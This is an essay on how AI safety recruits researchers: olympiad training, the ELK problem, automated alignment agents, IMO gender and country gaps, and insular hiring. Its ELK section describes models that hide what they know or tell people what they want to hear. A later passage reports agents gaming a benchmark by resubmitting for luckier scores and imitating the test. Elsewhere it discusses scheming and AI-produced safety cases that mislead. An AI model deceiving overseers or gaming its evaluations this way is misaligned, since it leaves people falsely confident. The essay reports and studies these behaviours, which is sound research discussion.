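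Gowers's distinction between problem-solvers and theory-builders is different from the distinction between solving problems and finding them. Erdős was a problem-solver in Gowers's sense and also one of the great finders of problems. Theory-builders need problems too. According to *Mathematics without Apologies*, quoted in Cook's *Problem solvers and theory builders*, curiosity about problems guides the growth of theories, and even Alexander Grothendieck, among the most ambitious theory-builders, was working on specific old questions. So a former contestant who likes sharp, self-contained problems may still be good at finding them.

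Contestants do have to adjust when they move to research. In *against the research vs olympiads mantra*, Evan Chen (2016) lists Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, among the mathematicians who tell them this. Chen describes a forum discussion in which someone asked what problem a brilliant young contestant could not do. Another person answered, "most of the problems worth asking", but expected that to change within two years. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* similarly describes contests as closer to real mathematics than school lessons are, but still very misleading about it.

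Tao's later work also shows a recognisable taste. Corfield (2007), in a blog post also called *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, used Gowers's distinction to explain why the aesthetic of Tao's blog differed from the one Corfield's own readers mostly admired. Researchers often call this sort of preference "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth the time. It can matter more than speed, since someone who solves two problems a year, half of which matter, contributes more than someone who solves six, of which one in ten matters.

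Gowers, following Atiyah, thinks the mathematical results that last are mostly those that people can organise and explain briefly to the next generation. Atiyah complained about people who go on "beavering away" at abstract theories without being able to say what they are for. Mathematicians have had a long time to develop their taste, but alignment researchers can't wait a generation to find out which of their results lasted.

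### Why the choice of problem matters more in alignment

Solving a dull problem wastes some of a mathematician's time, but correctly solving the wrong alignment problem may also convince people that a dangerous system is safe. No jury has checked that the right alignment problem has a solution, as a jury would for a competition problem. Researchers have never agreed on which problem is the right one, as MIRI's dispute with Steinhardt and Amodei in 2013 showed.

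In the Second World War, the American air force chose its pilots partly by IQ. Csikszentmihalyi says that in a sudden emergency, very clever pilots tended to follow the manual even when it had no answer. The air force therefore asked the psychologist J. P. Guilford for a test of creativity, but Csikszentmihalyi knows of no data showing that Guilford's tests saved any pilots. The case against contests in alignment is also easy to believe, but hardly anyone has measured it.

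### Turning a worry into a problem

The best example of someone stating a new problem in alignment comes from Paul Christiano, the IMO silver medalist who had attended MIRI's workshops and was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by 2021. Many researchers worried by then that an advanced AI might know something had gone wrong and not say so. That December, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this worry into a question that others could work on.

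Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any series of actions, and another part chooses actions that should result in the camera showing the diamond in its place. But the camera would show the same thing if a thief took the diamond and taped a photograph of it over the lens. To forecast the picture accurately, the predictor may have to keep track of the thief and the photograph, so it may contain the information that the diamond is gone. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines the problem as how to train such a model to report the information it has about events off screen.

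The natural approach is to train a third part, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions. The trainers collect 10,000 cases in which they are sure whether the diamond is there, and reward correct answers. An honest reporter gets all 10,000 right, but so does one that answers with what a person watching the camera would believe, because the person is never fooled in these cases. The two reporters give different answers only when somebody successfully tampers with the camera, and the trainers have no correct answers for those cases.

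*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* shows the same difficulty with an imaginary chatbot that always says what its questioner is most likely to believe. It says yes when asked whether it is completely honest. When asked for an insight worthy of a superintelligence, it blames all problems on people the questioner already dislikes.

ARC's researchers worked on the problem by proposing a training method and then looking for a situation where it would fail. One possible method is to add cameras and hire better-informed people to label the cases. But a reporter could learn to imitate those people, and a clever enough thief could fool them too. Another is to favour the simpler of two reporters, in the hope that honesty is simpler than imitating a person. But the predictor may represent the world in concepts very unlike ours. If translating those concepts takes ten million parameters and modelling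 a human observer takes one million, this method selects the reporter that imitates a person.

ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so any conceivable counterexample of this kind, even an unlikely one, was enough to reject a proposal. ARC announced the work in *ARC's first technical report* without claiming a solution. It described its main contribution as many possible approaches and "a more precise discussion" of why the problem seemed hard and important.

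The format appealed to people outside ARC. One reader found the report better motivated, by the standards of mainstream machine learning, than much other work on alignment. The same reader suggested a tournament between people who build proposals and people who break them, and ARC replied that it was planning a contest for proposals only.

That contest, held in early 2022, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)*. Prizes of $50,000 and $100,000 went unclaimed, and no proposal has survived the search for counterexamples. The wiki page is a machine-written summary, so these details deserve some caution. The payments averaged about $1,400 per proposal, which is cheap for getting that many people to think hard about one question, but ARC was paying for promising ideas and ways of ruling things out, and it still had no answer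 when the contest ended.

Other researchers have since run experiments on the problem. EleutherAI wrote in its own *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that it seems to "capture a core difficulty in alignment". In one line of work, researchers train language models to give false answers in certain contexts and then look for the correct answers in the models' internal states. Longterm Wiki reports that this recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful answers. The researchers could check the recovered answers because they had planted the falsehoods themselves, but they would have nothing to check against if a model knew more than they did.

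### What a precise question leaves out

ARC's precise version of the problem left out some of the original worry. In ARC's example, a diamond is either in a vault or not. But people also want to know whether a plan is fair, or whether they would approve of it if they understood it, and there may be no fact inside the model that answers this. An AI could also report everything truthfully to a company that doesn't care. Even a complete solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would leave open the question in the title of adamShimi's February 2022 post, *Is ELK enough?*

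Demanding a method that works in the worst case protects against false comfort, but it may also lead researchers to reject methods that would work on every system anyone builds. An engineer who refused to open a bridge until nobody could imagine it falling would never open one. ARC could answer that a highly capable AI, unlike a bridge, might look for weaknesses in its inspectors' reasoning.

People who distrust contest training can object that this was a neat problem with prizes, some distance from real systems. But researchers had worried about deceptive AI for years without being able to say which proposals failed or why. Once the problem was stated exactly, someone with no connection to ARC could submit an idea and learn what was wrong with it. Stating a worry exactly enough for a stranger to work on it is rare and valuable, and the defenders of mathematicians seem to be right about this.

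But this is a better argument for training in mathematical research than for training in contests, because IMO contestants are given the exact question and never have to write it. Contests probably do help with the next stage, finding the case that breaks a proposal, since contestants spend years checking whether proofs cover every case. Christiano is a medalist who can both state problems and find flaws in proposals, but we can't tell from his example where he learned to state problems, and nobody knows how many medalists never learned.

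This may also be why Bowman valued other research skills above world-class IMO results. A supervisor can give a new researcher an exact question, but this happens less often as the researcher becomes more senior.

### Automated researchers on set problems

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon claimed that his computer program could repeat famous discoveries, such as the elliptical paths of the planets, in a few minutes. He concluded that creativity was just fast problem-solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one, because he gave the program the relevant information and a method for solving it, whereas the original scientists had to decide what information was relevant.

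AI systems have since become very good at solving problems set for them, including IMO problems. Alignment researchers have now tried such systems on problems in their own field.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. (The first author is Chen Yueh-Han, not the olympiad teacher.) The researchers chose ten failures, including deceiving users, flattering their opinions and inventing facts. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and checked its score. It then tried again, and could build on the other agents' findings.

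The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five such tests. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

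For comparison, they paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the computers for training.

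Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents could run experiments and learn from them, while the human researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about three percentage points in their scores, the highest score would be about eight points too high, compared with about three for the highest of four human ideas. Not all of the improvement was luck, because the agents' leading method also beat the untrained model for each of the ten failures on a test that the agents had never seen.

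In 30 further runs, Chen and colleagues told the agents to start from one of the researchers' ideas. More surprisingly, these runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. So agents can already make some of the choices that people describe as taste. But in both sets of runs, the agents were reading papers by human researchers and choosing among methods for a goal that somebody else had set.

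Exploring a wide range of ideas did not seem to matter much either. The variety of the agents' methods stayed flat or fell slightly while their scores rose. The art students who explored more beforehand tended to make more original drawings, but they had no score to improve.

Before the agents started, people had made the most important choices, which were what failures to study and how to test for them. When the agents trained against one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to new situations, so a poor choice of tests would have produced methods that only appeared to work. Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the test.

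Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic, which makes the agents, so replication by outsiders would be useful. The authors claim only that AI may soon help with well-understood failures, and contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

### Where no score exists

AI agents have done worse when success was a matter of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model ended much the same way. These are only two cases, and people may be harsh judges of alternatives to their own work. Still, the agents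 had the questions but lacked an agreed score that would show, after each attempt, whether they were getting closer.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment tasks are fuzzy and that people are bad at judging the results. AIs doing this research could therefore produce a convincing case that the next system is safe, containing mistakes that neither they nor their human colleagues can see, and leave the humans wrongly confident. The paper sets aside the possibilities that the AIs sabotage the work or fail in ways everyone notices.

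A reporter that gives the answers people want to hear would cause this kind of mistake. People who can find the flaw in a convincing argument will be in demand if AI systems produce far more arguments, and olympiad training may be good preparation for that work. It is probably less useful for inventing yet another method of raising a score, if an agent will do that for $4 an hour. A contest result can still be evidence of a person's ability even when a machine could win the contest, but employers will care about it less if the work left for people is mainly deciding what to test.

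None of this research compares alignment researchers who trained for contests with those who did not. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels thought that others could adapt their method to new fields, and an alignment version would be fairly cheap. A training programme could give every newcomer the same vague worry, such as that a model behaves well only when there are signs that someone is watching, and a day to turn it into a question worth a year's work. Experienced researchers would rate the questions without knowing who wrote them. The organisers would then compare the ratings of newcomers who had reached a national olympiad final with those of newcomers who had similar degrees but had not.

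With 64 people in each group, the organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If one newcomer in six has reached such a final, they would need about 380 newcomers to get 64 finalists, which would probably take several years of intake or several programmes working together. The judges might disagree as much as the art critics did. They could also be wrong about which questions matter, so it would be worth checking five years later which questions anyone had found a use for.

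## Who and what these networks leave out

Even that experiment would include only people who had already found an AI safety training programme. Some teenagers who could do the work never enter a contest or hear of a camp. Some adults apply for jobs in the field but aren't hired because nobody there knows them. Others have skills that neither contests nor trading firms select for.

### Girls at the IMO

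From 1993 to 2015 the American IMO team averaged 0.2 girls a year, according to Education Week (2015). The six countries with the highest averages, which included Bolivia, Albania and Slovenia, had between 1 and 1.3. The 2025 American team had one young woman and was the second in a row to include one, according to the MAA. *The Trends in Gender and Nationality at the International Math Olympiad*, a student project by Truong (2025), shows that the numbers of girls and boys worldwide have both grown, and that the number of boys has grown more. The girls' share has not necessarily fallen, because there were so few girls to begin with (none in 1968).

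Average ability does not explain the gender gap. *An annotated bibliography of work related to gender in science* (2014) quotes research that found no difference between girls' and boys' maths skills in grades 2 to 11. More boys than girls still score in the top 5% or 1%, but that difference correlates with measures of inequality between the sexes, and in the United States it has narrowed considerably, faster than a purely biological difference would.

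The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because the six best countries are all small. Suppose girls and boys have the same average score, but boys' scores are spread 10% more widely. Among students who score at least as high as the top 1% of girls, boys would then outnumber girls by 1.7 to 1, and the ratio would be larger at higher levels. A country that picks the best six of 80,000 teenagers, roughly as Slovenia does, would have about 1.1 girls on its team, while one that picks from 16 million, as the United States does, would have about 0.4. The 10% is only an assumption, but it shows that population size alone could account for much of the difference between Slovenia and the United States. The American team would still have half as many girls as this assumption predicts.

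Some of the missing girls probably never started competing. Education Week pointed out that many American contestants train at special summer programmes rather than in ordinary schools, and asked how students end up there. A girl whose school has no maths club must first find out that such programmes exist.

Recruiters who look beyond their usual sources can easily find girls who are strong at mathematics. The 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad had 219 contestants from 56 countries (Australian Maths Trust, 2025). Donors who paid for printed copies of HPMOR in 2019 had already thought of this contest.

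### Countries and family money

Three weeks before the 2026 contest, IMO (2026) announced that Bermuda, Ethiopia, Kuwait and Lebanon would send observers to learn how to enter a team. Ethiopia has well over 100 million people, but a recruiter who relied on IMO medals could not have found anyone on an Ethiopian team. Some countries that compete don't fill their places either. The 117 teams in Shanghai brought 666 contestants out of a possible 702.

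There is good reason to think that these networks miss able people in poorer countries. Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO contestants from poorer countries earned fewer doctorates than contestants from richer countries with the same scores. If a lack of money and limited access to universities can hold back people who reached the IMO, they presumably hold back many more who never came close to qualifying.

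Nobody seems to have published the family incomes of IMO contestants, so the effect of money on who competes within a country is mostly guesswork. Camps such as SPARC are free, but applicants still benefit from years of preparation that somebody had to pay for or volunteer to teach.

Much of the entry-level work in AI safety is unpaid or badly paid, which favours people with savings or a partner's salary. A reader of Transformer said that a researcher who can't fund herself has to shape her plans to appeal to whoever will pay her living costs.

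### Why small groups hire people they know

Alex Altair, an independent researcher, recently chose the members of a new team called Dovetail. He told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier", because he would have to vet a stranger from the internet. Another AI safety organisation received 670 applications for one job, and just reading them would take 56 hours at five minutes each.

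A small group also has a statistical reason to prefer acquaintances. Suppose one in ten strangers would do the job well, compared with one in two people recommended by a trusted colleague. The group sets a test that 80% of good candidates and 20% of the others pass. A recommended candidate who passes has an 80% chance of being good, while a stranger who passes has only a 31% chance. If the tests are independent, a stranger has to pass three to look like a safer choice than a recommended candidate who has passed one.

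Each group can be right to hire its friends even though the field as a whole loses many good candidates. Suppose colleagues recommend two people, of whom one is good on average, and 670 strangers apply, of whom one in ten is good. A recommended person is more likely to be good than a stranger, but the strangers include 67 good candidates.

Shared reading and vocabulary serve the same purpose as a recommendation but take less effort. Someone who has read the standard books and can explain what "inner alignment" means (whether a trained system has adopted the goal its developers trained it on) has probably thought about AI risk for months. But a candidate can also pick up the language by living in Berkeley and going to the community's parties. In interviews from 2026, five people involved in hiring described questions about a candidate's values, such as which events the candidate had attended,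 that mostly tested familiarity with the community.

The same interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine candidates said they didn't know what employers wanted to see. Separately, someone with more than twenty years in public health, much of it in government, had heard from several people that former officials are too rigid for AI work.

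These complaints come from people who volunteered to talk about their difficulties, and some employers had reason to be cautious. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did better. But this is a reason to give more strangers work trials, since the organisation would have missed its best candidate if it had relied on CVs.

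The field's online forums also screen who can contribute. On LessWrong, where 56.5% of members work in computing, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution by hand, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site for researchers, admits people whom existing members trust, and its moderators say that working in alignment is not enough to qualify. These rules keep out many poor contributions, and most academic journals are harder to get into, but journal reviewers are supposed to assess papers from people they have never met.

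David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This insularity can lead to duplicated work. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, keep rediscovering existing methods. Safety researchers are also largely separate from those in AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers and finds that researchers in each field mostly collaborate with one another, though both fields use words such as "alignment".

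### What Ahmed and her colleagues found

The best-known outside study of these habits is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. The paper examines how the AI safety community forms and keeps itself going.

Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink that the research team started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund to see who did AI safety work. The team then examined four activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that these activities strengthen one another. In their example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and follows the forums. She takes a job at a company that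 builds language models and, in her spare time, reads safety papers posted on the same forums. At each step she meets more people who share her concerns, and some of them produce the evidence she relies on.

In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that most of the people she interviewed had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They had also read many of the same books, including MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. She found most of them very earnest, and many seemed to want somewhere to discuss these ideas without embarrassment. But she thought the field was less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggests, and that people in it picked what they liked from philosophy and geopolitics.

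Her description fits the route from contests to camps to jobs very well. It is less clear that AI safety is unusual, because the study has no comparison group. Economists also read the same books, marry one another and cite their friends. The study also started with the Future Fund, which effective altruists ran, so it was almost certain to find close ties to effective altruism. A researcher who started with university computer security departments might have found a different network.

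The study also had a critical purpose. It appeared in a special issue whose contributors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, wanted to examine how a small group of industrialists shapes discussion of AI. Ahmed regards much of the fear of human extinction as speculation. Someone who thinks the danger is real would see the same forums, fellowships and think tanks as a sensible, organised response to it. Ahmed partly concedes this when she says that the community uses such institutions as they were designed to be used.

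Insiders said little in reply, at least on LessWrong, where one might expect them to respond. When somebody posted the paper's abstract and introduction there, nobody disputed the argument or defended the field. One reader complained that the text was hard to read and the main point hard to find, the poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and a third comment was about formatting.

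Transformer's article, which is otherwise critical, contains a better reply. AI safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, so naturally they all know one another. Until quite recently most academics thought alignment was "very fringe", as Krueger put it. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The field could not hire people who wanted nothing to do with it. But this explains the networks of 2012 much better than those of 2026, when the field is what Saphra calls a "super, super hot topic" and has plenty of students.

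How narrow the field looks depends on how one defines AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Ahmed and colleagues' description of people who want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" and contrasts it with broader definitions that include accidents and misuse. An engineer who stops hospital software from misreading scans works on AI safety under the broader definitions, but she would probably never meet anyone from MIRI.

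People in a close network can also trust each other's work instead of checking it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's test of its main claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure is also a little unfair, since other people can usually replicate a result only after it is published. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations, so the researchers were willing to admit weaknesses, but they lacked somebody outside the group to look for the ones they had missed.

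### Experiments, institutions and the public

Contestants and traders usually learn within days how well they did, so they get little practice at spending a year on an experiment that may show nothing. Alignment experiments are often quick, which suits them. According to Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, people who expect superhuman AI within two years are also reluctant to take on slow work.

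In 2025, a group of researchers quoted by Transformer warned that AI safety researchers could produce bad science because most of them know one another and already expect AI to misbehave. The group compared work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years earlier to teach language to apes. The ape researchers cared deeply about the question and read too much into what the animals did. Experimental psychologists learn to design controls against this mistake, such as having somebody who doesn't know the hypothesis score the results, but maths contests don't teach that skill.

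People who know how institutions fail would be useful too. Alameda's staff could price a trade but not keep track of the firm's money. AI companies also have institutional problems. A former OpenAI employee said that many policy, communications and legal staff read research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Safety engineers and economists have studied such incentives for decades, but recruiting through olympiads and trading interviews would not find these people.

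Law, politics and public writing are further still from what contests reward. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community raised the alarm about AI before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. The article suggests that a violent attack, which the campaign group PauseAI condemned, may have been a foreseeable result. One attack is too little evidence for that. The claim about the missing coalition is easier to accept, because the field introduced itself to newcomers with a 2,000-page novel about the scientific method, which was never going to reach most voters.

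### The case against training mainly researchers

In 2025 some people in the field began to argue that its training programmes were making this worse. By one count, only three of the more than twenty full-time AI safety fellowships were for people who did not want to be researchers, and each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet 25 leaders in effective altruism who were surveyed about the skills they most needed ranked leadership, policy knowledge and dealing with the media highest.

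According to this argument, people who want to run an organisation or talk to politicians often have to get into a research fellowship first, because employers recognise these fellowships. Suppose 2,000 people apply and the programme takes the best 100 researchers. If skill at research and skill at advocacy are unrelated, only about one of the 20 best advocates will get in. The rest may conclude that AI safety has no use for them. The two skills probably overlap somewhat, so the loss would be smaller.

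An experienced hiring manager disagreed about one important case, the job of managing researchers. He would choose a former research fellow over someone with a business degree, because he could teach the researcher to manage but could not teach the manager enough to set research priorities. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed. The mathematician had once taught maths to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation, and all of them dropped out. The person who had made the original argument said this had changed their mind.

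AI safety organisations that recruit through these networks may have given up too much experience in other fields. The case for choosing people with mathematical talent is convincing for the head of a research team, but much less so for a lobbyist, a lawyer or a press officer, who needs to understand the research but does not have to choose between experiments. An organisation that trains a talented mathematician to brief senators may get a decent lobbyist in three years. It could instead hire a lobbyist with ten years' experience and spend a few months teaching her about AI.

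Programmes have changed somewhat since. ML4Good, which runs short courses on machine learning and safety, created a non-technical version about governance. MATS added a track for people who want to build up the field rather than do research in it, and the Talos Network helps people enter governance. These are sensible additions, but a few new courses do not yet make much difference to a rejected applicant who competed with 669 others.

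### Whether recruitment is now wider

The defence of the early networks is that a tiny field had to look where talent was cheap to find. This is a good defence of SPARC in 2012 and of MIRI's first workshops, but it has weakened as the field has grown richer. A tiny part of what the field's largest funder now spends would pay people to read strangers' applications properly.

Later programmes accept applications from anyone, and far more people now apply, but this doesn't show that applicants come from a wider range of backgrounds. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The new applicants could all be computer science graduates from the same thirty universities. The surge may even have made selection narrower. If a programme doubles its places while applications rise twentyfold, an applicant's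 chance of getting in falls to a tenth of what it was, and busy selectors will be tempted to rely on what they can check quickly, such as a famous university, a medal or a friend's name.

MATS has published its alumni's degrees, but there seem to be no public figures on the sex, country, family income or previous contacts of applicants to the main programmes or of the people admitted. Figures for both groups are necessary. Suppose 15% of those admitted to a programme were women. The programme should look at how it selects people if women made up 30% of applicants, but at where it advertises if they made up only 15%. The same comparison would show whether a stranger with good work has as much chance as an applicant who already knows the mentors, if the organisers first scored the work without seeing names.
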